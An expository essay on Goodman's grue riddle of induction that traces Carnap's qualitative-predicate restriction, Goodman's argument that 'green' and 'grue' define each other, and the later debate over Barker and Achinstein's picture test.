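# Is "grue" disqualified because it refers to a time? The qualitative predicate objection and Goodman's symmetry reply

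## The grue problem and Carnap's restriction to qualitative predicates

The grue problem, also known as the new riddle of induction, is a puzzle in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations support predictions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) published an early version in 1946 and the famous one, which uses the invented word "grue", in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. In inductive reasoning, we extend a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, every emerald observed so far has been green, so we infer that the next one will be green too. Goodman pointed out that the same observations always fit other patterns, some of which lead to the opposite prediction. People can easily tell the good patterns from the bad but find it very hard to say what the difference is.

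An obvious suggestion is that the bad patterns implicitly refer to a date, while a word such as "green" describes only a quality. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher and logician then building a mathematical theory of induction, worked out a careful version of this suggestion in his 1947 reply to Goodman's early paper.

### Marbles and emeralds

Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, imagined someone who draws one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE day (8 May 1945, when the war in Europe ended). All 99 marbles are red, and we expect the hundredth to be red too. Now let "S" mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and non-red". All 99 marbles are also S. If 99 red marbles support the prediction that marble 100 is red, then by the same reasoning 99 S marbles support the prediction that marble 100 is S. But marble 100 is drawn after VE day, so it is S only if it is not red.

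Nobody takes the second prediction seriously. In Goodman's words, it "gains no whit of credibility" from the evidence. He called predicates like "red" projectible because their observed instances support the prediction that further cases will satisfy them. "S" is not projectible, and he asked how to define the difference in general. He put the question to Carnap, Carl Hempel, Paul Oppenheim and Olaf Helmer, who had all recently tried to define exactly when, or how strongly, evidence confirms a hypothesis. Their definitions relied on the logical form of sentences, and the two arguments have the same form. Both go from "a1 is such-and-such, a2 is such-and-such", and so on up to a99, to "a100 is such-and-such".

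Goodman added a case in which the wording of the evidence changes the strength of a prediction instead of reversing it. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, an observer would be fairly confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If the evidence lists the tosses one at a time, Hempel and Oppenheim's theory multiplies the observed frequencies (two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third) and gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 4/27. If the evidence groups the tosses in threes, all 32 triples show the pattern, and the prediction gets a degree of confirmation of 1. Goodman did not think that requiring the evidence to include everything observed would solve the problem. Even 96 tosses in no order would then count as one large pattern, and the theory would give degree 1 to its exact repetition. If the evidence also included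 the unique date of each toss, nothing could repeat.

In 1955, Goodman replaced the marbles in his example with emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a fixed time t and green, or not so examined and blue. A thing is "bleen" if it is examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. Suppose that t has arrived and that every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one of them has then also been grue, so the evidence formally supports "all emeralds are grue" as fully as it supports "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses give different predictions for the next emerald, which nobody examined before t. It will be blue if all emeralds are grue, and green if all emeralds are green.

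Two definitions of grue are in use, and they are easily confused. If a miner digs up and examines an emerald before t, and it stays green for ever, the two definitions classify it differently after t. On Goodman's own definition, the examination definition, the emerald is still grue after t, because it is green and was examined before t. On a common variant, the date definition, a thing is grue at a given moment if it is green then and the moment is before t, or if it is blue then and the moment is t or later. On this definition, the emerald is grue until t and then stops being grue because it stays green instead of turning blue.

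The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue therefore has different implications under the two definitions. On the date definition, it implies that every emerald changes colour at t. On the examination definition, it does not imply that anything changes colour, but it does imply that the emeralds nobody had examined by t are blue, which is odd, since all the examined ones were green. The marble predicate is like the examination definition in that no marble changes colour on VE day.

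Goodman had already called the reference to time "inessential" to the problem in 1946, and he gave a second version of S to show this. In this version, the numerals on the marbles are only names and don't indicate order, and "S" means "red and not a100, or non-red and a100". The first 99 marbles are again all S, and the prediction for a100 is again that it is not red. This S mentions no time but does name a particular marble, so an objection to the form of the predicate has to cover more than references to time, as Carnap's did.

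### What Carnap's system needed from its language

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap outlined a theory that assigns a number c(h, e), the degree of confirmation, to a hypothesis h on evidence e. He thought of this degree as partial entailment. If e entails h, then h is true in every possible situation in which e is true. If c(h, e) is 3/4, then h is true in three-quarters of those situations, by a suitable measure.

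To count situations, Carnap needed a fixed, simple language with names for individuals, a finite list of predicates, and the usual logical words. An atomic sentence applies one predicate to the right number of names, as in "a1 is red". A state-description assigns true or false to every atomic sentence, and so describes one way things could be, as completely as the language allows. Carnap gave each state-description a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The degree of confirmation c(h, e) is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which e and h are both true, divided by the total weight of those in which e is true. He also required the theory to treat all individuals alike, so that swapping their names never changes a result.

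Many ways of assigning weights meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the measure Carnap singled out gives equal weight to each possible overall tally, then divides that weight equally among the arrangements that produce the tally. With 100 marbles and the single predicate "red", there are 101 possible tallies, from 0 red marbles to 100, and each gets a weight of 1/101. Only one arrangement has all 100 marbles red, so it gets the whole 1/101. A hundred arrangements have exactly 99 red marbles, so each gets 1/10,100. Only two arrangements fit the evidence that the first 99 marbles are red: all red, and all red except the last. Their weights add up to 1/100. The all-red arrangement makes up 100/101 of that total, so the degree of confirmation for a red hundredth marble is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

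This calculation does not depend on what the predicate means. If "S" replaces "red" throughout, the hundredth marble is S, and therefore non-red, to degree 100/101. In the language with "red", it is non-red only to degree 1/101. The theory treats all individuals alike and does not take into account when they were drawn, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two languages.

The theory already had a partial defence in its requirement that primitive predicates, the ones a language takes as undefined and uses to define others, be logically independent. Otherwise some state-descriptions would describe impossible states. "Red" and "S" are not independent, because a marble drawn by VE day is S if and only if it is red. No single language can therefore have both as primitives, and the two conflicting predictions never arise in the same system. *A Query on Confirmation* grants this but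 finds it "of little help", because a language whose only predicate is "S" also meets the requirement, and in that language the unwanted prediction still follows. Goodman also doubted the requirement, since it places a logical condition on the informal explanations of what the predicates mean, which stand outside the system. The theory still needed a reason to reject the language that starts from S.

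### Carnap's requirements of 1947

Carnap (1947) tried to supply one in *On the application of inductive logic*. He set out three conditions that a language must meet before inductive logic is applied to it. Fraser MacBride (2021) quotes and examines them in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*. The first is logical independence. The second, simplicity, requires primitive predicates to stand for qualities and relations that cannot be analysed into simpler components. The third, completeness, requires the language to be able to express every purely qualitative property and relation.

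The simplicity condition is the one Carnap aimed at Goodman. He ruled that S must not serve as a primitive "even if there were a simple word for it in English", because it is a complex property and a proper language has to spell it out. In such a language, the puzzle about marble 100 no longer arises. With "red" as the primitive, the 99 observations are of red marbles, and the prediction that marble 100 is S becomes the prediction that it is non-red, which has probability 1/101.

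Carnap admitted that it is often very hard to decide whether a property is simple. His clear case of a simple one was a particular shade of blue. He thought being a dog is complex, even though we recognise dogs at a glance without reasoning, because we can analyse what we recognised if pressed. He also counted "raven", "house" and "milk" as complex, then S, and then, as still more obviously complex, "brother", "electrically charged" and "schizophrenic". The other predicates on this list are respectable ones that people project every day, so complexity alone cannot be what is wrong with S. Complexity only rules a property out as a primitive.

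Carnap had a separate classification for the question of which properties are projectible. According to Plate's *Qualitative Properties and Relations*, the individuals named in Carnap's language are best regarded as positions, like points in space and time, and its primitive predicates stand for directly observable qualities or relations. Carnap sorted properties by what it takes to express them in this language.

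| Class | What expressing it takes | Carnap's example | Carnap's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely qualitative | Primitive predicates, no names of individuals | A shade of colour | All projectible |
| Purely positional | Names of individuals, no primitive predicates | Being position 023 | Certainly not projectible |
| Mixed | Both | Being red and not being 028 | Probably not projectible |

Carnap was inclined to think that mixed properties (the last row) are not projectible, but he added that the matter "requires further investigation" and called his whole answer tentative.

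This hesitation matters because S is a mixed property. Its definition uses both "red" and "VE day", and "VE day" names a position. Grue is mixed for the same reason, with t in place of VE day. So are bleen and the dateless version of S, which needs the name "a100" and looks very much like Carnap's own example. In 1947 Carnap was sure that such predicates could not be primitives but much less sure that they could not be projected, although he is often remembered as the philosopher who banned them from induction.

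Carnap's more confident claim, that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, faces an apparent counterexample. Plate, following Cohen's 1989 argument, describes a predicate like grue that applies to things that are green and observed before the first interstellar journey, or blue and not observed before then. It contains no dates or names of places or things. As far as anyone knows, it may be purely qualitative in Carnap's sense, since his definition covers whatever the primitives can express without names. Yet it is no more projectible than grue. The example leaves open whether *only* purely qualitative properties are projectible, but it shows that a ban on names and dates would still allow some predicates just like grue.

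Carnap's definition of a purely qualitative property raises a further difficulty because it depends on which predicates are primitive. A property is purely qualitative if primitive predicates can express it without names, so S would qualify in a language that took "S" as primitive. Carnap's classification therefore gives the result he wanted only if S is already excluded from the primitives, and only the requirement of simplicity excludes it. His 1947 answer thus depends on the idea that some properties are simple and others are not, whatever words a speaker has.

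### Goodman's rejoinder and Carnap's unease

Goodman attacked that idea in his reply, *On Infirmities of Confirmation-Theory*, which appeared alongside Carnap's paper. MacBride quotes the reply's central passage. Goodman took Carnap to assume "that there are absolutely simple properties" into which others may, and sometimes must, be analysed. He found this obscure, and whether a property is analysable seemed to him "quite as ambiguous as the question whether a given body is in motion". A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is really moving. In the same way, Goodman held, a property is unanalysable only relative to a sphere of reference and a method of analysis. If he was right, Carnap would have to say in which frame S is complex and why induction should use that frame.

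Carnap replied in 1948 but did not defend the point. He admitted to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and absolute completeness, and said he hoped to replace both with relative concepts of the usual kind.

MacBride argues that in the 1947 exchange Carnap relied on the metaphysical claim that some properties are simple in any language. This is surprising because Carnap was the most famous opponent of metaphysics in twentieth-century philosophy, and in 1936 he had written that the choice of primitive predicates is a matter of convention. MacBride sees the claim as a forerunner of David Lewis's later theory of natural properties. His main evidence is that Carnap insisted S must be analysed even in a language with a single word for it. If simplicity were relative to a language, S would be simple in that language, and its speakers would have nothing to analyse.

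The 1948 reply seems to be even better evidence that Carnap did not mean simplicity in a relative sense. If he had, he could have told Goodman so, but he wrote instead that he would like to find relative concepts in future. MacBride also cites Richard Jeffrey, later a close collaborator of Carnap's, who wrote in 1966 that Goodman had been right to object and that Carnap would surely have withdrawn the requirement. This adds less, since Jeffrey was looking back at the same two papers. But Carnap's commitment to simple properties was limited. He offered no theory of them and said only that the concept "seems clear enough for many practical purposes". MacBride calls him a reluctant metaphysician, who assumed simple properties because he could see no alternative at the time.

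Carnap returned to the matter in work published in 1971, after his death, where he separated "descriptional" primitives such as "blue" and "green" from mixed, "descriptional-locational" ones such as "grue" and "bleen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a practical question about which language to adopt for inductive reasoning. But Hilary Putnam complained in 1983 that Carnap had in effect postulated "a metaphysical pointer" to the right predicates, and MacBride declines to settle whether that is fair to the later Carnap. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, defends Carnap by arguing that the system can express the assumption that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but was never meant to justify it. That may well be right about Carnap's programme, but it leaves Goodman's question of 1946 unanswered. By 1955, Goodman had moved on from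 simplicity to attacking the claim that "green" is free of dates, on the ground that "green" and "grue" can each be used to define the other.

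## Goodman's reply that green and grue define each other

Goodman made this attack in about four pages of *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. He first worked through the simpler rules against mentioning dates and found that each one excludes either too little or too much. The argument about "green" comes near the end of those pages.

### Rules that look for names

The rules are meant to capture a real contrast. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the hypothesis that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the hypothesis that all the men in the room are. Goodman called hypotheses like the one about copper lawlike, meaning that their instances confirm them. The hypothesis about third sons could only be true by accident, and one might blame this on its reference to a particular room. "All emeralds are grue" would then seem to have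 the same fault, because it refers to a particular time.

The simplest rule bans any hypothesis that mentions a particular thing, place or time. It doesn't ban "all emeralds are grue", because the date appears only in the definition of "grue". The rule is also easy to evade in the cases it does cover. It bans "all men in this room are third sons", but anyone can coin the word "roomer" for the men in this room and write "all roomers are third sons" instead.

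Banning hypotheses that contain a name or a date doesn't work any better if we also check the sentences equivalent to them. If we ban a hypothesis only when every equivalent contains a name or a date, we ban nothing, because we can always coin a word that gives an equivalent without one. A ban that applies when even one equivalent contains a name or a date rules out every hypothesis. "All grass is green", for example, is equivalent to Goodman's sentence "All grass in London or elsewhere is green". Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, summarises the difficulty by saying that "grue" does not itself refer to a time or place, while every predicate can be analysed into terms that do.

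The London sentence looks like a trick, because replacing "London" with "Paris" would make no difference. An objector could fairly say that only names that make a difference should count. The argument about "green" also answers this objection.

The objector next restricts predicates instead of whole hypotheses, allowing only purely qualitative ones. Goodman pointed out that this doesn't help if "purely qualitative" is defined by the same tests previously applied to hypotheses. If it means "equivalent to some expression without names", then "grue" qualifies, since it is equivalent to itself. If it means "equivalent to no expression with names", then "green" fails, since it is equivalent to "green and in London, or green and elsewhere". Carnap avoided both results by classifying predicates relative to a fixed list of primitive ones, but he then needed a reason for choosing that list.

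The objector's remaining claim is that we can tell whether a simple enough predicate involves a time or place by inspecting its meaning. Goodman replied that he did not know how to do this. He could sort predicates into qualitative and positional only by first asking which of them support predictions, which is what the sorting was meant to help us decide.

### The symmetry argument

Goodman expected protest at this point. Surely anyone can see that "green" and "blue" are purely qualitative, while the meanings of "grue" and "bleen" involve the time t? He answered that this is how things look to someone who starts from "green" and "blue". Let E stand for "examined before t". An English speaker defines the odd words like this:

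- grue = (E and green) or (not-E and blue)
- bleen = (E and blue) or (not-E and green)

Now imagine a speaker whose language has "grue" and "bleen" as its primitives. She can define our words as follows:

- green = (E and grue) or (not-E and bleen)
- blue = (E and bleen) or (not-E and grue)

We can show that her definition of "green" is correct by replacing "grue" and "bleen" with their English definitions. "E and grue" becomes "E, and either (E and green) or (not-E and blue)". Nothing is both E and not-E, so this reduces to "E and green". By the same steps, "not-E and bleen" reduces to "not-E and green". The whole definition therefore reduces to "(E and green) or (not-E and green)", which is equivalent to "green".

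Four emeralds cover all the combinations:

| Examined before t? | Colour in English | Word in the other language | Her definitions give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue | E and grue, so green |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen | E and bleen, so blue |
| No | Green | Bleen | Not-E and bleen, so green |
| No | Blue | Grue | Not-E and grue, so blue |

The definitions also work for things of other colours. A ruby is neither green nor blue, so it is neither grue nor bleen, and the formula correctly counts it as not green.

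These definitions depend on reading "not examined before t" in a wide sense that includes things nobody ever examines. As Hooker noted in *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel* (1968), the phrase could also mean "examined after t". On that narrower reading, an emerald that is never examined is neither grue nor bleen, whatever its colour. A speaker who started with only those two words and the examination dates could not then distinguish green emeralds that are never examined from blue ones.

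On the wide reading, the two pairs of definitions match exactly. If we exchange "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout, each pair becomes the other. A rule against predicates whose definitions mention t therefore excludes "grue" when we apply it to English, and "green" when the other speaker applies it to her language. Objecting instead that "grue" joins two colours with an "or" doesn't help, because her definition of "green" has an "or" in the same place. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, later used this symmetry against Goodman.

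Even a consequence that makes the grue hypothesis sound absurd has a counterpart for the green hypothesis. Hooker derives from "all emeralds are grue" that every green emerald was examined before t, and a grue speaker can likewise derive from "all emeralds are green" that every grue emerald was examined before t.

Goodman came close to this in *A Query on Confirmation*, where he said that a language with only "S" was as admissible as one with only "red". The argument also works for his dateless version of S, which meant "red and not a100, or non-red and a100". A speaker who starts from that S can define "red" as "S and not a100, or non-S and a100". Whether a predicate's definition names an individual thing is therefore no better a guide than whether it mentions a date.

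The date in the definition of "green" also makes a difference, unlike "London" in the sentence about grass. Let t be the start of 2030, and suppose the other speaker wrongly writes 2040 in her definition of "green", while her "grue" and "bleen" still use 2030. Somebody first examines a green emerald in 2035. It is bleen, because nobody examined it before 2030. But because somebody examined it before 2040, her faulty definition counts it as green only if it is grue, and so wrongly excludes it. An objector who bans only the dates that make a difference must still say which language to look for them in.

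### Defining "examined before t" without a date

Goodman's formulas have a further consequence, which shows how little the form of a definition reveals about a predicate. Consider only things that are either green or blue and not both. Among these, any one of "green", "grue" and "E" can define itself out of the other two by the same pattern:

- grue = (E and green) or (not-E and not-green)
- green = (E and grue) or (not-E and not-grue)
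- E = (green and grue) or (not-green and not-grue)

Each of the three predicates applies exactly when the other two both apply or neither does, so any two determine the third. This holds for all four emeralds, since the examined green one is green, grue and E, and each of the others satisfies only one of the three predicates.

Without the restriction to green or blue things, the formula for E would wrongly count an unexamined ruby as examined before t, because the ruby is neither green nor grue. Hooker's formal version of the puzzle avoids this by using "not green" in place of "blue", but this makes an unexamined ruby grue.

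The formula for E defines "examined before t" without mentioning a time. In a language that describes only green or blue things and takes "green" and "grue" as primitives, "examined before t" would count as purely qualitative by Carnap's definition, although it is clearly about a time. This helps Goodman, because it again shows that the results of tests based on definitions depend on the choice of primitives. But it also helps the objector, because it shows that a predicate can be about a time even when its definition doesn't mention one.

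### How far the argument reaches

Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on the language a speaker starts with. This defeats rules based on the form of definitions. Such a rule cannot favour "green" until somebody has decided that "green" is a primitive and "grue" is not, and that decision is what needed justifying. Jared Warren observes in *Counterfactuals and Grue* that some philosophers doubt whether anyone could have "grue" and "bleen" as part of a mother tongue, but that nobody challenges Goodman's premise that "green" can be defined in terms of them.

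Goodman sometimes claimed more. *Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox* quotes his later book *Problems and Projects*, where he ruled out any general way of telling projectible predicates from the rest by their syntax or semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes the two languages as symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties. By themselves, the four definitions show only that the words can change places in a set of formulas. Whether the words are also alike in every respect that bears on their meaning depends on what else gives a word its meaning.

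The symmetry does not make "green" and "grue" equally good for making predictions, and Goodman never thought it did. He accepted "green" as projectible and rejected "grue". Decades later, Goodman (1984) still held that using the wrong categories "will make an induction invalid no matter how true the conclusion", and gave grue as an example. He based the distinction on entrenchment, a predicate's record of past use in predictions. People have projected "green", and other words that apply to the same things, far more often than "grue". Goodman held that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

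The symmetry between the definitions also allows disagreement about facts. Someone who takes "grue" and "bleen" as primitives can agree with us about every emerald. Her prediction that the next new emerald after t will be bleen is equivalent to our prediction that it will be green. She disagrees with us only if she projects "grue" and expects a blue one. Warren gives the example of a grue predicate dated to 2020. Anyone who projected it could prove that an emerald first observed after that date was blue, but would then look at the emerald and see that it was green. The example shows that projecting "green" and projecting "grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds, so choosing between them is more than a choice of vocabulary. It does not solve the riddle, because another grue predicate with a later date fits all the emeralds observed so far.

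Warren makes a similar point about what would have happened in other circumstances. A green emerald that somebody has observed would still have been green if nobody had observed it, so it would not have been grue. A speaker with "grue" and "bleen" as primitives can agree, and will say that it would have been bleen. If she insists that it would still have been grue, and means the same by "would" as we do, then she believes that the emerald's colour depends on whether anyone observed it, which Goodman's definitions don't commit her to.

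The argument does not show that "green" refers to a time. Every date has its own "grue" and "bleen", and "green" can be correctly defined using each pair and its date. If a word referred to every date that appears in a correct definition of it, "green" would refer to every date. Goodman needed only the weaker conclusion that having such a definition counts no more against "grue" than against "green".

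### The appeal to meaning

The objector's best answer is that a predicate's meaning does not depend on every word that can be used to define it. "Grue" gets its meaning from Goodman's definition, which mentions t, and an English speaker who had never heard of t would not understand it. The definition of "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" is true, but people learned "green" without it and would understand the word just as well if nobody had ever coined "grue".

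*Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox* supports this answer with the definitions that link "green", "grue" and "E". Using "grue", we can define "examined before t" from "green", and "green" from "examined before t". Yet being able to tell that a thing is green does not let us tell whether it was examined before t. The paper gives a parallel case with one property that a mechanical procedure can always check and another that no procedure can always check. We can construct a similar case with evenness and any uncheckable property of numbers by coining a word for the numbers that have both properties or neither. With that word, we can define each property from the other, but we can still check whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, and the uncheckable property is no easier to check than before.

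Goodman would not have accepted the distinction between a definition that gives a word's meaning and one that is merely true. In July 1947, the year of his exchange with Carnap, he wrote to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White about the word "analytic", which philosophers use for sentences that are true by virtue of meaning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he told them that he did not know how to apply the word. He said he could not define "projectible" either, but he could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible. From his point of view, then, the objector was trying to explain projectibility using a notion that Goodman did not know how to apply.

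He developed these doubts in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). "Unicorn" and "centaur" apply to the same things, since neither applies to anything, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman traced the difference to compounds such as "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture", which apply to different pictures. He proposed that two terms have the same meaning only if they and all their compounds apply to the same things. For any two terms, one can always construct matching compounds that apply to different things, so he concluded that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning and that likeness of meaning is a matter of degree. On this view, even "grue" and the English phrase that defines it are not strictly synonymous.

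Goodman also did not think that a good definition has to capture a word's meaning. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), he gave the example of points in space, which can be defined as certain sets of straight lines or as certain endless series of shrinking spheres. These definitions identify points with different things, but both serve geometry because they preserve the relations between points. If definitions need only preserve such relations, the appearance of t in a definition of "grue" or "green" is poor evidence about what the word means.

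Few objectors would share such thorough doubts about meaning, and Goodman tried not to rest his reply on them. In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* he mentioned the obscurity of "the meaning" of a predicate only in passing, and said that even apart from this, the claim to see by inspection which predicates are qualitative was wrong. Without those doubts, though, the formulas are not enough to support his reply, because the objector accepts them and appeals to something else. His reply also requires that a speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would find "grue" as simple as we find "green", and would find that "green" involves a date. That depends on what she would have to know to learn and use her words, including whether she would need a calendar to apply them. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein took up this question in 1960.

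## Barker and Achinstein's tests and "Positionality and Pictures"

Goodman's argument was about how speakers can define their words, but Barker and Achinstein asked what speakers can do with them. In "On the New Riddle of Induction", published in the *Philosophical Review* in 1960, they imagined giving matching tasks to two people, Mr. Green and Mr. Grue. If Mr. Grue has to know a date to do his task and Mr. Green doesn't, then "grue" and "green" differ in a way that their symmetrical definitions don't show.

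### The picture test

*What is the New Riddle of Induction?*, an essay on the University of St Andrews website, describes the task. Mr. Green gets two black-and-white pictures of the same patch of grass, one from before t and one from after. He has to paint the grass green, so he uses green paint on both. Mr. Grue gets the same two pictures and has to paint the grass grue. He should use green paint on the earlier picture and blue on the later one, but he can't tell which is which unless somebody tells him the dates or he has some extrasensory way of detecting them.

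The test suggests a criterion for positional predicates that does not depend on definitions. A predicate is positional if someone with ordinary senses must know a date or a place to tell whether it applies to a thing, even when she can look at the thing as closely as she likes. By this criterion "green" is not positional, even if correct definitions of it mention t.

If we add events to dates and places, the criterion also does better than Carnap's ban on names. The grue-like predicate about the first interstellar journey then counts as positional, because nobody could apply it to a newly found stone without knowing whether the journey had taken place.

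### Grue paint

Goodman replied with "Positionality and Pictures", a three-page note printed directly after the article. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* instead discusses a reply from his defenders, many of whom have complained that the task is unfair. They say Mr. Grue was given green and blue paint only because those are the colours that English speakers talk about. If he had grue paint, he could use it on both pictures. If Mr. Green had only grue and bleen paint, he would have to use grue on the earlier picture and bleen on the later one, so he would be the one who had to ask for the dates. According to the essay, Joseph Ullian gave a version of this reply in *More on "grue" and grue* (1961). Ullian called grue and bleen "shmolors" instead of colours, and said that Mr. Grue would shmolor both pictures grue.

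Whether this works depends on how a painted picture has to match its subject. One of the pictures dates from after t, so the painting must also happen after t, when we would call grue paint blue. Mr. Grue puts it on both pictures. We would object that the grass in the earlier picture was green. He would answer that it was grue, as his paint is, so they match. If a picture has to match its subject in colour, Mr. Green can use whichever pot looks green, but Mr. Grue needs the dates. If it has to match in shmolor, Mr. Green is the one who needs the dates, because Mr. Grue can use one pot for everything. The black-and-white pictures give no reason to prefer either rule.

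Goodman's general view of resemblance blocks the obvious answer that a good colour picture resembles its subject and a blue picture does not resemble green grass. Olson, in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, an Oxford thesis, quotes Goodman's suggestion that the fact that a term applies to certain things may "constitute rather than arise from" a similarity among them. Goodman supported this kind of view by counting. Suppose the world contains only three things: a green card, a green emerald and a blue sapphire. The card and the emerald belong together to exactly two classes, the pair of them and the whole trio, and so do the card and the sapphire. If having a property is just belonging to a class, then the card has as much in common with the sapphire as with the emerald. Something has to pick out the properties that matter, and Goodman thought our habits of using some words rather than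 others do this.

Olson replies that most of us expect more of a property than membership in a class, and that people, whatever concepts they have, can see that things are alike. That seems right about the card and the emerald. It is less clear that this reply helps with the pictures, because on the date definition all the grue things at any given moment also look alike, since they are all green before t and all blue from t onwards.

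The essay's objection to grue paint is instead that Mr. Grue has no way of knowing that the paint in the pot is grue. Suppose he has lost track of the date. Paint that looks green to us is grue if t has not yet come and bleen if it has, so Mr. Grue, unlike Mr. Green, can't check his paint just by looking at it.

We can test this objection with a single colour sample. Let t be the start of 2030. In 2029, Mr. Green and Mr. Grue each paint a card with the same ordinary green paint. Mr. Green writes "green" on the back of his card, and Mr. Grue writes "grue" on his. In 2035 they hold the cards, which haven't faded, against a green emerald. On the date definition, the cards and the emerald are now all bleen. Both men agree that they match. If two things are each either green or blue, they share a colour at any given moment exactly when they share a shmolor, so holding them side by side can never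 favour either man. But while Mr. Green's label is still correct, Mr. Grue's is now wrong, and if he trusts it he will call a bleen emerald grue. To avoid this mistake, he has to know that t has passed.

Goodman's defender can say that Mr. Grue's card is useless as a sample because it has changed shmolor. We would likewise throw away a green card that had faded in the sun. Mr. Grue's card failed as a sample only because the paint stayed green. If the paint had turned blue at t, his label would still be correct and Mr. Green's would be wrong.

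This is a good reply to anyone who wants to use the sample before t. In 2029, nobody can say which label will last without predicting whether the paint will stay green or stay grue, and which of these to predict is the original riddle. So we can't use the sample to decide which predicate to project. The sample may still show a difference between the two words, since Mr. Grue needed the date to correct his label, while Mr. Green could check his by looking.

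### Shirley's objection

Everything so far has used the date definition, but Goodman used the examination definition, which depends on whether anyone examined a thing before t. Edward Shirley pointed this out in *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981), and argued that Barker and Achinstein had misread "grue" and "bleen" and that their arguments are irrelevant to the predicates Goodman defined.

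Shirley seems to be right about the picture test as described above. Both pictures show the same patch of grass, which somebody photographed, and so presumably examined, before t. On Goodman's definition, the patch is therefore grue as long as it is green, in 2035 as well as in 2029. Mr. Grue should use green paint on both pictures, as Mr. Green does. He has to know that the pictures show the same patch and that one of them dates from before t, but he doesn't have to know which.

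The test is easy to repair, though. We can give Mr. Grue pictures of two patches, one that people examined before t and one that nobody examined until later. He should now paint the first green and the second blue, and he can't do so without knowing which is which.

The sample card also gives a different result on Goodman's definition. Suppose that Mr. Grue gets out his card in 2035 and compares it with four stones, none of which has ever changed colour:

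| Thing in 2035 | On the date definition | On the examination definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Grue's green card, painted in 2029 | Bleen | Grue |
| Green stone, first examination in 2029 | Bleen | Grue |
| Green stone, first examination in 2035 | Bleen | Bleen |
| Blue stone, first examination in 2029 | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue stone, first examination in 2035 | Grue | Grue |

On the examination definition, the label on the card is still correct, so Mr. Grue doesn't need to replace it. But the card is useless for sorting stones. Both green stones look just like it, though only one is grue. The blue stone from 2035 looks nothing like it and is also grue. On the date definition, Mr. Grue could have sorted all four stones by eye once he knew that t had passed, but on the examination definition he also has to know each stone's history.

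Two other versions of the test show this. *Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008), a blog post, sets t at 2020 and imagines taking an emerald to a grue speaker in 2025. However long he looks at it in perfect light, he will still have to ask when somebody first observed it. The post accepts his use of "grue" as a primitive, since it objects to the property the word stands for. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* reports a similar case from Simon Blackburn's *Reason and Prediction* (1973), in which a man gets a tray of emeralds after t. He can't pick out the grue ones unless he knows which ones people had examined before t.

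Before t, Mr. Grue needs to know the same thing under both definitions. Looking at a stone counts as examining it, so if he knows that t has not yet come, he can call every green stone he sees grue under either one. After t, he needs to know only that t has passed if he uses the date definition, but under the examination definition he must know whether anyone examined the stone before t. If he knows that someone did, he doesn't need to know today's date.

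So Shirley's correction removes the original picture test but leaves Mr. Grue worse off. It also makes the reply about paint harder to accept. On the examination definition, a pot of green paint from 2029 and a pot of blue paint that nobody examined until 2035 are both grue. Mr. Grue is supposed to treat them as the same paint, and it is hard to see how he could unless they looked the same to him.

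Shirley did not think the matter depends on how things look to Mr. Grue. In the 1981 paper, Shirley claims to show that human beings could have different sensory terms from ours, without answering the separate question of whether Mr. Grue sees things as grue.

### Could Mr. Grue simply see that a thing is grue?

So far, Mr. Grue has had eyes like ours and has had to work out his answers from the colour and the date. His defender may say that this treats him as an English speaker who is translating. Perhaps someone who grew up with "grue" would see that something is grue without working it out.

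Martin, in *"Grue" and Innate Ideas*, argues that such a person is possible, using the date definition with the start of 2000 as the time. For Martin, having the idea that goes with a word means being able to sort the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. Martin calls it a mistake to object that a man with the idea of grue would have to look at a clock around midnight before he could say what colour a spinach leaf was. The leaf would look grue to him shortly before midnight but not shortly after. He would be very puzzled to find that the grass and the traffic lights had all changed colour overnight, but he wouldn't need a clock to notice.

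This story is coherent, but something must explain why the leaf looks different to him. As we have described the case, the same light reaches his eyes before and after midnight, so something in him must change at midnight. It works like a clock, even though he never consults it. If it ran an hour slow, he would keep calling green leaves grue for an hour after midnight.

Blackburn drew a stronger conclusion. According to *What is the New Riddle of Induction?*, he held that knowing a thing is grue always involves knowing both its colour and either the present date or the date when someone first examined it. Knowing that it is green involves knowing only its colour. He thought extrasensory powers would make no difference, because anyone who could sense that an emerald was grue would also have to know when, relative to t, someone first examined it.

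That seems to go too far. Martin's man sorts leaves correctly without any belief about the date. He could work out whether t had passed if he could also tell which leaves were green, since a green leaf is grue before t and bleen afterwards. But if he sees only shmolors, he has nothing to compare them with. A safer claim is that his sorting must depend on the date, whether or not he knows it.

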